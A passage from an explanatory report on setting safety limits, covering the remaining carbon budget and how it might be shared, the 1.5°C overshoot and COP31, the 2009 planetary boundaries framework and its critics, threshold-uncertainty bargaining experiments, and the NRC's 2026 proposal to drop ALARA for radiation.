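Revisions can also enlarge a budget. Better methods and data made the IPCC's 2018 estimate for 1.5°C about 300 billion tonnes higher than its 2013 methods would have given. Corrections of this size are tolerable while a budget is large. The estimates for 2°C are still close to each other, at 1,050 and 1,055 billion tonnes from January 2026. When a budget is near zero, a correction can matter more than anything governments do in a year, and a government that had based a law on the 1.5°C figure would have had to keep amending that law.

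### Who may emit the rest

Physics determines the size of the budget but not how to divide it, because a tonne of CO2 has the same effect on the atmosphere wherever it is emitted. Governments have argued about three main rules for sharing it. The first divides the budget in proportion to current emissions, which favours countries that emit a lot. The second gives everyone alive the same amount, and the third gives less to countries that emitted more in the past.

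The 130 billion tonnes that remained in January 2026, divided equally among 8.3 billion people, come to about 16 tonnes each, roughly what the average American's fossil fuel use emits in a little over a year. The table uses rounded populations and yearly fossil emissions of 12.2 billion tonnes for China, 4.9 billion for the United States and 3.3 billion for India. It excludes emissions from land use.

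| Country | Share by current emissions (billion tonnes) | Equal share per person (billion tonnes) | How long the equal share would last at current emissions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| China | 42 | 22 | 1.8 years |
| United States | 17 | 5.5 | 1.1 years |
| India | 11 | 23 | 7 years |

Under the first rule, every country's share would last equally long, a little over three years. That makes it the least disruptive rule, but it rewards countries for having emitted heavily, and the average Indian would get about a sixth of the average American's allowance.

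The third rule gives still more extreme results. The remaining budget plus everything emitted since 1850 comes to about 2,900 billion tonnes. With 4% of the world's people, the United States would be entitled to roughly 120 billion, but it has emitted more than 400 billion from fossil fuels alone. The excess of about 300 billion tonnes is more than twice the remaining budget for the whole world. Critics object that Americans living today did not cause most of those emissions, and that earlier generations did not know the harm they were doing. The second objection has weakened over time, because more than half of all fossil CO2 has been emitted since about 1990, when the IPCC published its first report.

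In 2009 the German council WBGU, whose arithmetic had supported the 2°C target, proposed a world budget of 750 billion tonnes of CO2 for 2010 to 2050, divided among countries by population, with countries free to trade their shares. At the emission rates of the time, the American share would have lasted about six years, the Chinese 24 and the Indian 88. Rich countries would have had to buy large emission allowances from poor ones. Governments did not adopt the plan, and under the Paris Agreement each country chooses its own contribution.

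As a result, the budget has never worked as a cap the way a dose limit does. An employer can tell from a worker's record how much of the 50 mSv remains, but no country has a legal share of the carbon budget to compare its emissions with. Countries can therefore exhaust the budget together without any of them breaking a rule.

### Passing 1.5°C

In 2024, the average global temperature was more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level for the first time in a calendar year. Human activity caused 1.36°C of that warming. Climate Change Tracker's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* attributes the rest to El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, and to unusually warm water in the North Atlantic. Observed warming fell to 1.39°C in 2025. Scientists usually judge the Paris goal by an average over about 20 years, so one hot year does not breach it.

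The underlying warming is steadier and easier to project. At 1.37°C in 2025 and rising by 0.27°C a decade, it will reach 1.5°C after

(1.5 − 1.37) / 0.027 = 4.8 years,

or around 2030. In the Global Carbon Project's *The Global Carbon Budget* (2025), the researchers wrote that a breach now seemed inevitable, since four years were too few to rebuild the world's energy system.

Growth in total CO2 emissions slowed to 0.3% a year between 2016 and 2025, from 1.7% a year in the decade before. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, largely because a conflict involving Iran closed the strait of Hormuz and disrupted oil supplies. But it expects peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia, linked to a strong El Niño, to push total emissions to a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

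Many scientists and officials therefore now speak of overshoot, in which the temperature passes 1.5°C and later returns. In principle the carbon budget works in reverse. Lowering the temperature by 0.1°C would mean removing

0.1 / 0.45 × 1,000 = 222 billion tonnes

of CO2 from the air, or about five years of current emissions, after emissions had already reached zero. If warming peaked at 1.7°C, returning to 1.5°C would take about 444 billion tonnes.

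People now remove about 2.2 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air each year, almost all of it by growing forests and other vegetation. At that rate, lowering the global temperature by 0.1°C would take a century, even if all emissions had ended. Newer methods, including machines that capture CO2 from the air, remove less in a year than the world emits from fossil fuels in half an hour. Cuts in methane emissions could help, because methane breaks down in about a decade, but they could not replace CO2 removal on this scale.

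Forster and colleagues note that removing a tonne may not fully undo the warming caused by emitting one, especially when the amounts are large, so temperatures might fall back less than calculated. A species that dies out at 1.7°C also stays extinct after the temperature returns to 1.5°C. Overshoot is therefore worse than staying below the limit, even if the final temperature is the same.

### The court and the Antalya conference

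In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave a unanimous opinion on what international law requires of states on climate change. The UN General Assembly had asked for it after a campaign by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu. The Paris Agreement itself commits governments more firmly to 2°C, but the judges treated 1.5°C as its main temperature goal because governments had agreed on the lower figure in decisions at later climate conferences.

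The court concluded from this that each government has limited freedom to choose its contribution. A national plan must reflect the country's highest possible ambition, and the plans together must be capable of achieving the 1.5°C goal. States also have a duty under customary law to prevent serious harm to the climate, even if they have not joined the climate treaties or have left them. A state that fails in these duties, for example by licensing or subsidising fossil fuel production, may have to pay for the damage if the injured country can show a sufficient causal link.

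The opinion is not binding, and the judges did not divide the carbon budget among countries. They held that the effort the law requires of a country depends partly on its means and past emissions, which leaves the dispute over shares to later cases. They also set a standard that national plans may be unable to meet in full. If the budget runs out before the plans take effect, the plans can hardly keep warming to 1.5°C, unless the goal allows for returning to that level after an overshoot.

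Governments did not resolve this at their next two conferences. In Belém in November 2025, they spoke of limiting the size and length of any overshoot. In Antalya a year later, they failed to agree on the main political text. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected a draft that did not clearly mention curbing fossil fuels. Writing for a network that campaigns for developing countries, Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026). They report that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weak provisions on finance.

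The dispute was partly the old one over each country's share. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) describes widening rifts over equity, historical responsibility and money. *COP31 ends without Antalya pact* (Wright, 2026) reports that governments were still divided over how to respond to overshoot. They also postponed a decision on guidance for national plans, the instrument the court had relied on. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries endorsed a target of meeting 35% of the world's final energy demand with electricity by 2035, which may reduce emissions but does not cap them.

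### Whether a passed limit still matters

Some critics think the target has become ineffective. The German political scientist Oliver Geden argued in *Nature* in 2015 that climate advisers had kept ambitious targets looking achievable by assuming huge removals of CO2 later in the century. This in effect let governments exceed the budget now and plan to make up the excess later. On this view, a promise to return to 1.5°C decades from now constrains nobody in office today. Politicians can repeat the goal without acting on it, and each missed deadline makes the next one less credible.

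Defenders reply that damage grows with each tenth of a degree and that 1.5°C was never a boundary between safety and disaster, so passing the limit makes further cuts more valuable. A fixed number also lets people measure how far the world has gone beyond what governments agreed, and lawyers can use it in court. If governments replaced it with 1.7°C, they would be rewarding their own failure, and low-lying islands would lose the standard they fought for.

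Both sides are partly right, because 1.5°C has been used in two ways. It has largely failed as a cap on emissions, since the budget will probably run out before governments agree how to share it. But it arguably gained legal weight in 2025 as a standard for judging what governments do, just as it was becoming impossible to meet without temporarily exceeding it. The practical effect depends on whether national courts and governments act on the opinion.

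## From 2009: Planetary boundaries at the cautious end of an uncertain range

A carbon budget starts from a temperature limit that governments have already chosen. In September 2009, 29 scientists led by Johan Rockström of the Stockholm Resilience Centre tried to derive limits for the climate and other Earth systems from evidence about where abrupt changes might begin. *Planetary Boundaries* (Rockström, Steffen and colleagues, 2009) named nine processes that keep the planet stable and proposed limits for seven of them. Where the evidence gave only a range for the start of a dangerous change, the scientists set the limit at the cautious end.

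### Nine processes and seven limits

The group took the Holocene, the roughly 10,000 years since the last ice age, as its standard for a desirable planet, because farming and cities developed in those conditions. This was stricter than the standard of the German council, which had treated the warmer Eemian as tolerable when it argued for 2°C.

For each process, the group looked for a control variable, a measurable quantity such as the concentration of CO2. It defined a threshold as the value of that variable at which a natural system changes abruptly, and a boundary as the value people choose at what they judge to be a safe distance from the danger. Since nobody knows exactly where the thresholds lie, the group estimated a zone of uncertainty for each process and placed the boundary at the end the world would reach first. It acknowledged that the right distance depends on how much risk people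 are willing to take.

| Process | Control variable | Boundary | Far end of the zone | Level at the time |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Climate change | CO2 in the air (ppm) | 350 | 550 | 387 |
| Ocean acidification | Saturation of surface seawater with aragonite, the mineral in coral skeletons (% of pre-industrial level) | 80 | 70 | 84 |
| Ozone depletion | Loss of ozone outside the polar regions (%) | 5 | 10 | about 2 |
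| Nitrogen | Nitrogen taken from the air by industry and farming (million tonnes a year) | 35 | about 49 | 120 |
| Phosphorus | Flow into the oceans (multiple of the natural rate) | 10 | 100 | 8–9 |
| Freshwater | Consumption from rivers, lakes and aquifers (km³ a year) | 4,000 | 6,000 | 2,600 |
| Land use | Ice-free land under crops (%) | 15 | 20 | 12 |
| Biodiversity loss | Extinctions per million species a year | 10 | 100 | at least 100 |

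Nitrogen and phosphorus count as one process. The group proposed no numbers for the other two processes, chemical pollution and airborne particles. It concluded that the world had already crossed the boundaries for climate, nitrogen and biodiversity.

Each number also holds only if the world stays within all the other boundaries. Deforestation, for example, reduces how much CO2 the land can absorb. By the group's own count, the world had crossed three boundaries, so the remaining ones should arguably have been tighter from the start.

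### 350 parts per million

The CO2 boundary came from the history of the polar ice sheets. Geological evidence suggested that the planet was largely free of ice until the concentration fell to about 450 ppm, with an error of 100 ppm either way. The zone of uncertainty therefore ran from

450 − 100 = 350 ppm to 450 + 100 = 550 ppm,

and 350 became the boundary. If the group had used the central estimate, the concentration could have risen by another 63 ppm. The lower end meant that it had to fall by 37.

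The group also argued that the usual estimate of climate sensitivity, about 3°C for each doubling of CO2, was too low for the long run. It leaves out slow changes such as shrinking ice sheets, and including them gives about 6°C. By the formula for eventual warming, 350 ppm leads to

3 × log₂(350 / 280) = 1.0°C,

or 1.9°C with the higher sensitivity, so the boundary keeps warming below 2°C in both cases. At 450 ppm the two results are 2.1 and 4.1°C.

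In 2015 Will Steffen and colleagues revised the framework and cut the far end of the zone from 550 to 450 ppm. The boundary stayed at 350, because only the lower end determines it. But the same concentration now looked more dangerous. Globaia's *A Living Planet* (2026), a companion site to the latest assessment, puts CO2 at 426 ppm. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the zone, the chance that the world has already passed it is

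(426 − 350) / 200 = 38%

with the original zone, and 76% with the narrower one. The equal-likelihood assumption is only for illustration, since Rockström and colleagues attached no probability to the zone. That is a weakness of the method. A toxicologist who starts from the lower end of a benchmark dose's confidence interval usually states that the confidence is 95%. Without such a figure, cautious scientists can lower a boundary simply by drawing a wider zone.

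The climate boundary has a second control variable, the extra energy that human activity traps, in watts per square metre. The boundary was set at 1 and the zone ended at 1.5. The best estimate in 2009 was 1.6, with a range of 0.6 to 2.4, and the figure is now 3.1. By this measure the world had probably passed the upper end of the zone by 2009, while by the CO2 measure it was still in the first fifth.

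### Boundaries without a known threshold

The group knew of no global threshold for nitrogen, land use, freshwater, extinctions or ozone outside the polar regions. It included them because damage to these systems can push other processes towards their thresholds, and because many local collapses could add up to a global problem.

The 2009 planetary boundaries paper set the nitrogen boundary at about a quarter of the existing flow and called it "a first guess only". Factories and crops were then taking about 120 million tonnes of nitrogen a year from the air, mostly for fertiliser. Meeting the boundary would have meant cutting that amount by roughly 70%, although much of the world's food depends on it.

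For extinctions, the group started from the fossil record, in which between 0.1 and 1 species per million died out each year. It set the boundary at ten times the upper figure. Toxicologists also use round factors of ten, but to set limits below a harmless dose rather than above a natural rate. The group wrote that science could not yet provide a measure of how biodiversity regulates the planet, and offered the extinction rate as a stopgap.

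For phosphorus, the group had evidence of a threshold but set the boundary above it. Modelling suggested that a sustained inflow 20% above the natural rate could have depleted ancient oceans of oxygen. The boundary is ten times the natural rate, slightly more than people were already causing. The group chose this level because the change is slow. In its model, a thousand years at ten times the natural rate raised the oxygen-starved share of the ocean from 14% to 22%, well short of a global collapse. This is a defensible judgement about how far ahead to look, but it departs from the rule of setting boundaries at the lower end of the uncertain range, and the group expected even this inflow to cause widespread damage along some coasts.

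The Antarctic ozone hole was a threshold that the world crossed without warning, which shows why the group wanted a margin. The group nevertheless set its boundary for the rest of the ozone layer, where it saw no clear threshold but thinning would affect far more people.

### From three boundaries crossed to seven

Scientists counted three crossed boundaries in 2009, four in 2015, six in 2023 and seven in 2025. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) now updates the count every year. PIK's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026) reports that the world is further past all seven than ever before, and that only ozone and airborne particles have improved over the past decade. Sangomla's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026) reports that four of the seven are in the high-risk zone: climate, biosphere integrity (the new name for biodiversity),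 nutrient flows and synthetic substances. The other three, land, freshwater and ocean acidification, are in the zone of increasing risk.

The count of crossed boundaries has risen partly because scientists changed what they measured. In 2009 crops covered 12% of ice-free land, within the boundary of 15%. The 2015 revision measured the remaining forest instead, and by that measure the world had crossed the boundary. Freshwater joined the list after scientists switched from measuring how much water people consume to measuring how much of the land has unusually wet or dry rivers and soils. Synthetic substances had no numerical boundary in 2009. In 2023 Katherine Richardson and colleagues set one at zero release of inadequately tested substances, which the world was bound to exceed. Of the four additions since 2009, only ocean acidification kept the same control variable throughout.

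Some revisions loosened a limit. The 2015 team raised the nitrogen boundary from 35 to 62 million tonnes a year. It also added a second measure for biodiversity, the Biodiversity Intactness Index, which compares the abundance of species with pre-industrial levels. The Scientist describes this boundary as a 10% cutoff. The zone of uncertainty ran from a 10% loss to a 70% loss, so the cutoff depended almost entirely on the rule of setting boundaries at the lower end of the zone. The 2023 team replaced the index with the share of plant growth that people take or prevent.

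### Objections and replies

The biogeochemist William Schlesinger objected in a 2009 commentary that publishing a number for the start of danger may encourage people to go right up to it. He warned that slow, diffuse damage could continue for a long time while policymakers took comfort from being below a threshold. The planetary boundaries paper gave him some support, since it described the gap between 12% and 15% of land under crops as an "allowed" expansion of about 400 million hectares and predicted that farmers would use it up within decades.

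Setting each boundary at the lower end of the uncertain range partly addresses Schlesinger's objection, because a world that stops there has not yet entered the zone where abrupt change might begin. It doesn't address the objection where damage grows steadily with no threshold. ICRP faced the same problem with radiation and added a duty to reduce doses below the limit (ALARA), but the planetary boundaries framework has no equivalent duty.

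In 2013 the ecologist Barry Brook and colleagues questioned whether life on land has a global tipping point. They argued that the whole land surface would change abruptly only if ecosystems everywhere responded alike to the same pressure, or if a collapse on one continent spread quickly to others. Both seemed unlikely, because forests, grasslands and deserts respond differently and oceans separate the continents. They expected many local changes to add up to a fairly smooth global one, with no particular value at which to set a boundary.

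Terry Hughes and other scientists, some of whom had helped develop the framework, replied that the planet has changed abruptly before and that trade and migration are making the continents less isolated. They also admitted that nobody knows whether local tipping points can combine into a global one. Their reply is a good reason for caution, but it does not help in choosing a numerical limit.

The dispute sharpened in 2018, when Montoya, Donohue and Pimm, in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*, called the idea of a safe operating space for biodiversity vague and a source of harmful policies. They pointed out that the global extinction rate jumps briefly whenever the last member of a species dies, and asked why that should lead to planetary collapse. Averaging over a longer period removes the jump, but the boundary included no rule for choosing the period.

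Rockström and his co-authors answered that a boundary "is not equivalent to a global threshold or tipping point". The critics quoted this in their rejoinder, *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary*, and said they could not follow the distinctions between boundaries, tipping points, safe operating spaces and resilience. The 2009 paper had clearly distinguished boundaries from thresholds. But it had also introduced all nine boundaries as a way to reduce the risk of crossing critical thresholds, so readers could easily mistake every boundary for a threshold. Within days of the paper's publication, Legal Planet's *How useful are "planetary boundaries"?* (2009) had objected to a "complete shot in the dark" being presented as a firm limit. More recently, Pimm, Davies and Gittleman objected to the "ever-changing iterations" of the biodiversity boundary, which they consider misleading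 and harmful to conservation.

A limit can be reasonable without a threshold. The ICRP set one for radiation by calculating the risk at several doses and explaining which it found tolerable. Rockström and colleagues did not estimate how much harm 35 million tonnes of nitrogen or ten extinctions per million species would do, so readers cannot judge whether those boundaries are too strict or too loose. The CO2 boundary is better justified, because they linked it to a particular harm, the loss of ice sheets, and to evidence about when that harm occurred before.

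### Games with a hidden threshold

Governments may find it hard to act on even a well-founded range. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett argued that if countries knew exactly where a catastrophe began, "nature herself enforces an agreement", because any country that did too little would bring disaster on itself. When the threshold is uncertain, each country is tempted to do slightly less than its share. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with students in Germany in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*.

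Each group had ten anonymous players. Each player had €11, enough to buy 20 poker chips for a common pool, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. Each player also received €20 so that nobody would leave in debt. The players first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding. They then all contributed once, at the same time.

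With a threshold of 150 chips, 15 from each player were enough. That cost each of them €6 and returned €7.50, so everyone finished with

11 − 6 + 7.50 = €12.50,

not counting the extra €20. If nobody contributed, everyone finished with 11 − 15 = −€4. In the uncertain version, the threshold could be any number from 100 to 200, and a volunteer spun a computerised wheel to pick it after the players had contributed. A group could still guarantee its safety if everyone bought all 20 chips, which left each player with €10.

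Eight of the ten groups facing a known threshold of 150 reached it. None of the ten facing an uncertain threshold reached safety; nine had no chance of avoiding the loss, and the other had a 7% chance. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, by contrast, did not affect how well groups cooperated.

A short calculation shows why the width of the range matters. Suppose the other players' contributions and yours bring the total to the top of the range, so that the group is safe. By holding back one expensive chip you save €1 and give up €0.05, a gain of €0.95. If the range is R chips wide, you also create a 1/R chance of losing €15. Holding back therefore pays when

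15 / R < 0.95, or R > 15.8.

If the range is 10 chips wide, withholding a chip costs you €1.50 on average, so you gain by contributing it. If the range is 20 chips wide, withholding it costs you only €0.75 on average, so you gain by keeping your euro.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested ranges on both sides of this dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Including the two earlier versions, the experiment involved 500 students. Each row of the table covers ten groups.

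| Chips needed to avoid the loss | Average group total | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 150 | 151 | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 154 | 4 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 117 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 113 | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 77 | 0 | 18% |

In the second row, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid the loss still had between a 30% and an 80% chance of avoiding it. In the third row, no group had any chance, because even the highest total, 139 chips, was one fewer than the lowest possible threshold.

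Knowing that a threshold existed still increased contributions. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg compared these results with a game that had no threshold. Groups collected 49 chips on average without a threshold and 77 with one somewhere between 100 and 200. If climate negotiations work similarly, warnings of an uncertain catastrophe may lead countries to cut emissions more, but not enough to avoid it.

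### Publishing a range or a single number

Publishing 350 ppm without the range would not reduce the uncertainty about where the threshold lies. The players responded to real uncertainty about what would cost them money, and if governments believe that the ice sheets might survive 450 ppm, each still has a reason to emit a little more. Hiding the range would also deprive governments of information they need to decide how much risk to take, and they would probably find out.

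A single number might also help by giving countries a point to coordinate on, as 2°C did, but the games suggest that this is not enough. When the range was 140 to 160, 69% of players proposed a target of 160 and 64% pledged 16 chips, an equal share of that target, but only 33% contributed 16. In the narrower range of 145 to 155, fewer than half the players proposed the same target, yet groups did far better. Players with the wider range had little trouble agreeing on a safe number, but each could profit by contributing less than it required.

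Barrett and Dannenberg applied their model loosely to the original CO2 zone. Countries acting together would hold the concentration to 350 ppm, but countries acting separately might let it pass 550 ppm, unless the loss from crossing the threshold were large enough to deter each of them. According to Climate Central, Barrett thinks scientists would have to reduce the uncertainty almost to zero to change this, and that they can never do so.

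That view depends on the stakes. In the game, the dividing line is the loss divided by €0.95. If players stood to lose €100 instead of €15, the line would move from 15.8 to 105, and in theory even the range of 100 to 200 should no longer prevent cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test a loss that large. Their players were also identical and contributed only once. Governments differ greatly in wealth and vulnerability, but they meet every year and can respond when others break their promises.

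Governments can also create a penalty that does not depend on where the threshold for catastrophe lies. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that have not joined. A treaty can set a limit at the cautious end of the published range and penalise any country that exceeds its share, so each country knows exactly when it will be penalised even though the catastrophe threshold is uncertain.

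## 2015–2026: The American challenge to the linear model and ALARA

The United States still lets radiation workers receive 50 mSv a year, while ICRP has recommended an average limit of 20 mSv a year since 1990. Most American workers receive far less than 50 mSv, partly because their employers must also keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). In 2015 critics asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to abandon both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model behind it. The NRC refused in 2021. In July 2026, after the president ordered it to reconsider, the NRC proposed to keep the linear model and drop ALARA.

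### Cancer in nuclear workers and bomb survivors

The largest study of nuclear workers exposed to small doses is INWORKS, the International Nuclear Workers Study. David Richardson and colleagues published its latest results for solid cancers (those other than leukaemia and similar diseases) in the *BMJ* in 2023. They combined the records of 309,932 workers monitored for radiation in France, Britain and the United States, with an average follow-up of about 35 years. By the end, 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers. The death rate from these cancers rose by 52% for each gray of accumulated dose (90% confidence interval 27% to 77%).

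Hardly any workers received a dose near one gray. The average was about 20 milligray (mGy), for which this slope predicts a 1% increase. When the researchers restricted the analysis to doses below 100 mGy, the slope roughly doubled but became less certain. The result therefore did not depend on a few heavily exposed workers.

INWORKS also casts doubt on ICRP's decision to halve its risk estimate for small or slow doses. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers. If a gray raises that by 52%, it adds

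0.52 × 20% = 10 percentage points,

which is about the figure ICRP had before halving it. The calculation is rough, because the effect of radiation varies with age.

The researchers had no smoking histories for most workers, so they checked indirectly for the effect of smoking by leaving out lung cancer. The slope changed only modestly. They also could not count doses from medical X-rays or natural radiation, which over a career can add up to more than the dose at work. Leaving out those doses should not have created a slope where none existed, unless they happened to be higher in workers with higher job doses.

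The evidence from the atomic bomb survivors is more complicated. In 2017 Eric Grant and colleagues reported 22,538 solid cancers among 105,444 survivors and attributed 992 of them to radiation. In women, the risk rose in a straight line with dose, by 64% per gray. In men, the curve bent upwards. A dose of 1 gray raised their risk by 20%, but 0.1 gray raised it by only 1%, half of what a straight line would predict. With both sexes combined, the rise was statistically significant even among survivors with doses below 0.1 gray. A 2012 analysis of deaths had put the best estimate of a threshold at zero but could not exclude one below about 0.15 gray.

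### Why doses below 100 mSv are hard to study

Detecting the effects of small doses takes enormous studies, because halving the dose quadruples the number of people needed to distinguish an effect from chance. Even a study of a million people would not remove bias. At 10 mSv, ICRP's risk estimate of 5% per sievert implies that the death rate from solid cancers rises only from 20% to 20.05%. If the exposed group smoked very slightly more than the comparison group, the result could look the same. In its 2007 recommendations, which the NRC quotes in its proposal, ICRP gave both chance and bias as reasons for doubting evidence below about 100 mGy. It concluded that population studies generally cannot settle whether a few tens of millisieverts cause cancer.

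### The case for a threshold or a benefit

People who believe in a threshold point out that cells repair damaged DNA and that badly damaged cells can destroy themselves. They also cite experiments in which a small dose makes cells more resistant to a later large one. Supporters of hormesis go further and argue that low doses of radiation reduce cancer by stimulating these defences.

They also point to places with high natural radiation. On the coast of Kerala in India, where the sand is radioactive, researchers followed about 70,000 residents for ten years and found no increase in cancer with dose. But the 95% confidence interval ran from a 58% decrease per gray to a 46% increase, so it overlaps with the INWORKS range. In Taiwan, builders unknowingly used radioactive steel in apartment blocks in the early 1980s. A 2004 paper reported that the residents had about 3% of the expected cancer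 deaths, but it did not properly account for how young they were. A later study found that leukaemia was more common among residents who had received higher doses.

Critics of the linear model also argue that exaggerated fear of radiation can kill people, even if low doses do some harm. Japanese officials attribute more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the hardships that followed the 2011 disaster, including the evacuation.

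NRC staff gave the opposing biological argument in 2012. They argued that a threshold would exist only if DNA repair worked perfectly at low doses or if a single track of radiation could not cause harm, and they thought both unlikely. They also saw no reason why the body's defences should stop tumours caused by radiation more reliably than other tumours, some of which develop despite those defences. The evidence is consistent with a threshold at a low dose, but the case that low doses are beneficial is much weaker because it relies heavily on studies too small or poorly controlled to show a benefit.

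Even if there were a dose below which radiation did not cause cancer, that might not justify looser limits. The NRC cites a 2020 review which concluded that any such threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the annual limit for American workers.

### From the petitions to the executive order

In February 2015 the NRC received three petitions against the linear model. Together they asked it to double the limit for workers to 100 mSv a year, raise the public limit to the same level, abolish ALARA, and end the lower limits for children and pregnant women. If the linear model is right, a member of the public exposed to 100 mSv a year for 70 years would have roughly a one in three chance of dying from the radiation.

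The NRC denied the petitions in August 2021. It found no compelling evidence for basing protection rules on hormesis, and noted that no authoritative scientific body supported doing so. Some commenters had complained that ALARA imposed excessive costs. The NRC answered that ALARA required employers only to make reasonable efforts, not to reach the lowest possible dose.

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The goal was to expand American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. The order directed the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses below which employers would not have to reduce exposure further.

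The Energy Department acted first, removing ALARA from its own radiation rules. Representative Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, later called the principle "a foundational safeguard" and said that no level of radiation was safe, according to E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026). The linear model assumes that no level is safe, but she stated it as a fact.

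### What the NRC proposed

In its July 2026 proposal, the NRC rejects much of what the petitioners wanted. It finds too little evidence to refute the linear model and no suitable alternative. It also rejects a system based only on determinate limits, because scientists have not agreed on any threshold for cancer. The proposal would keep the ordinary yearly limits at 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public.

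The NRC objects to how employers and inspectors apply ALARA. It says employers have often pursued dose reductions "without a reasonable stopping point" because they fear penalties if an inspector finds a measure they could have taken. Inspectors may also enforce the duty inconsistently, since "reasonable" is subjective. Companies set their own benchmarks for how much to spend on avoiding a dose, and these are generally much higher than the NRC's.

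Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told reporters that designers of new reactors were "trying to hit a moving target" when they decided how much shielding to install, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. The agency considered simply clarifying that ALARA requires only reasonable measures, but decided that this would not solve the problem for long, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

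Instead the NRC would require a "graded approach", in which specific duties begin at specific doses. Employers would have to train workers expected to receive more than 1 mSv a year and monitor the individual doses of those expected to receive more than 5 mSv, as they already must. Neither duty directly reduces doses, although trained workers may avoid some exposure. The NRC plans to describe further measures, such as shielding and extra planning of work, in guidance.

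The proposal also relaxes several rules near the limits.

| | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who need to exceed 50 mSv in a year | Up to 100 mSv in exceptional cases, with a lifetime cap on the extra dose | Also up to 100 mSv if the five-year total stays within 250 mSv |
| Public dose above 1 mSv a year | Up to 5 mSv with permission | No fixed maximum, but NRC must approve each case |
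| Yearly public dose from a site's radioactive releases that triggers extra duties | 0.1 mSv for releases to air | 0.25 mSv |
| People caring for a hospital patient treated with radioactive material | Up to 5 mSv | Up to 20 mSv |

The first change lets workers carry forward unused dose from earlier years. A worker who had received 5 mSv in each of the past four years, and 5 mSv so far this year, would have used 25 mSv of a five-year allowance of 250 mSv, leaving 225 mSv. The yearly maximum of 100 mSv would limit the worker to 95 mSv more this year. Under ICRP's recommendations, the same worker could receive at most another 45 mSv this year, and no more than 100 mSv in any five years. The NRC reasons that cancer risk depends on the total dose over a lifetime, so one high year matters little if the long-term average stays low.

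### The price of avoiding a dose

The NRC's benchmark is $5,200 for each person-rem avoided, in 2014 dollars, or $520,000 per person-sievert. At a risk of 5% per sievert, this values preventing one death at

520,000 / 0.05 = $10.4 million.

ICRP called this quantity α in 1977. In the earlier example of a plant with 100 workers, the robot cost $500,000 per person-sievert avoided, and the benchmark is high enough that it would justify buying even that.

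ALARA therefore had a possible stopping point, but the NRC did not make it binding. Under the planned guidance, an employer could refuse any measure that costs more than the benchmark, provided doses stay within the limits. It is less clear whether the employer would have to adopt a measure that costs less than the benchmark. The NRC defines the graded approach as a way to ensure that nobody exceeds the limit, whereas ALARA was meant to reduce the risk to people already below it.

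The draft analysis estimates total savings of only about $10.5 million a year, with $9.53 million going to industry, $704,000 to the NRC and $244,000 to state regulators. If all the industry savings went to the country's 90-odd power reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year. The NRC could not quantify every benefit, and cheaper designs for new reactors might save much more. Still, these figures do little to support the claim that ALARA has held back nuclear power.

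The same benchmark shows how little doses would have to rise to cancel the savings:

10.5 million / 520,000 = 20 person-sieverts a year.

Spread over 100,000 workers, that is an extra 0.2 mSv each. Under the linear model, each year of such exposure would cause about one death.

### Objections to the proposal

Critics worry that doses will rise towards the limits. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that the NRC expects the remaining rules and industry practice to prevent this, and that Nieh does not expect major changes at existing large reactors. Current operators may keep their ALARA programmes, but a company building a new plant has no such programme, and shielding left out of the design may be expensive to add later.

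Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warns that people living near nuclear sites could receive more radiation. The NRC estimates that a person exposed for 70 years to releases at the proposed level of 0.25 mSv a year would have about a 9 in 10,000 risk of fatal cancer, compared with 3.5 in 10,000 at the current level. The agency considers both risks small compared with the ordinary 20% risk. The higher risk is still nearly 900 times the one-in-a-million risk that the FDA chose for residues in meat.

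The Union of Concerned Scientists objected to the executive order itself. Edwin Lyman, its director of nuclear power safety, warned in May 2025 that compromising the NRC's independence would make a serious accident more likely. The NRC's reasoning gives some grounds to suspect political influence, since in 2021 the agency defended the same duty against similar complaints about cost. But the agency resisted pressure to raise the basic limits. A report from Idaho National Laboratory had suggested a higher public limit, partly to make people accept radiation more readily.

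In a July press release, the NRC (2026) describes the dose limits as "well below levels associated with known health effects". This is hard to reconcile with INWORKS, which found more cancer deaths among workers with higher doses even when it counted only accumulated doses below 100 mGy. A worker exposed at the American limit would reach 100 mGy in two years. The NRC acknowledges that American workers rarely come near their limit because of efforts generally based on ALARA. Dropping the ALARA duty would be easier to defend if the NRC also adopted ICRP's lower limit.

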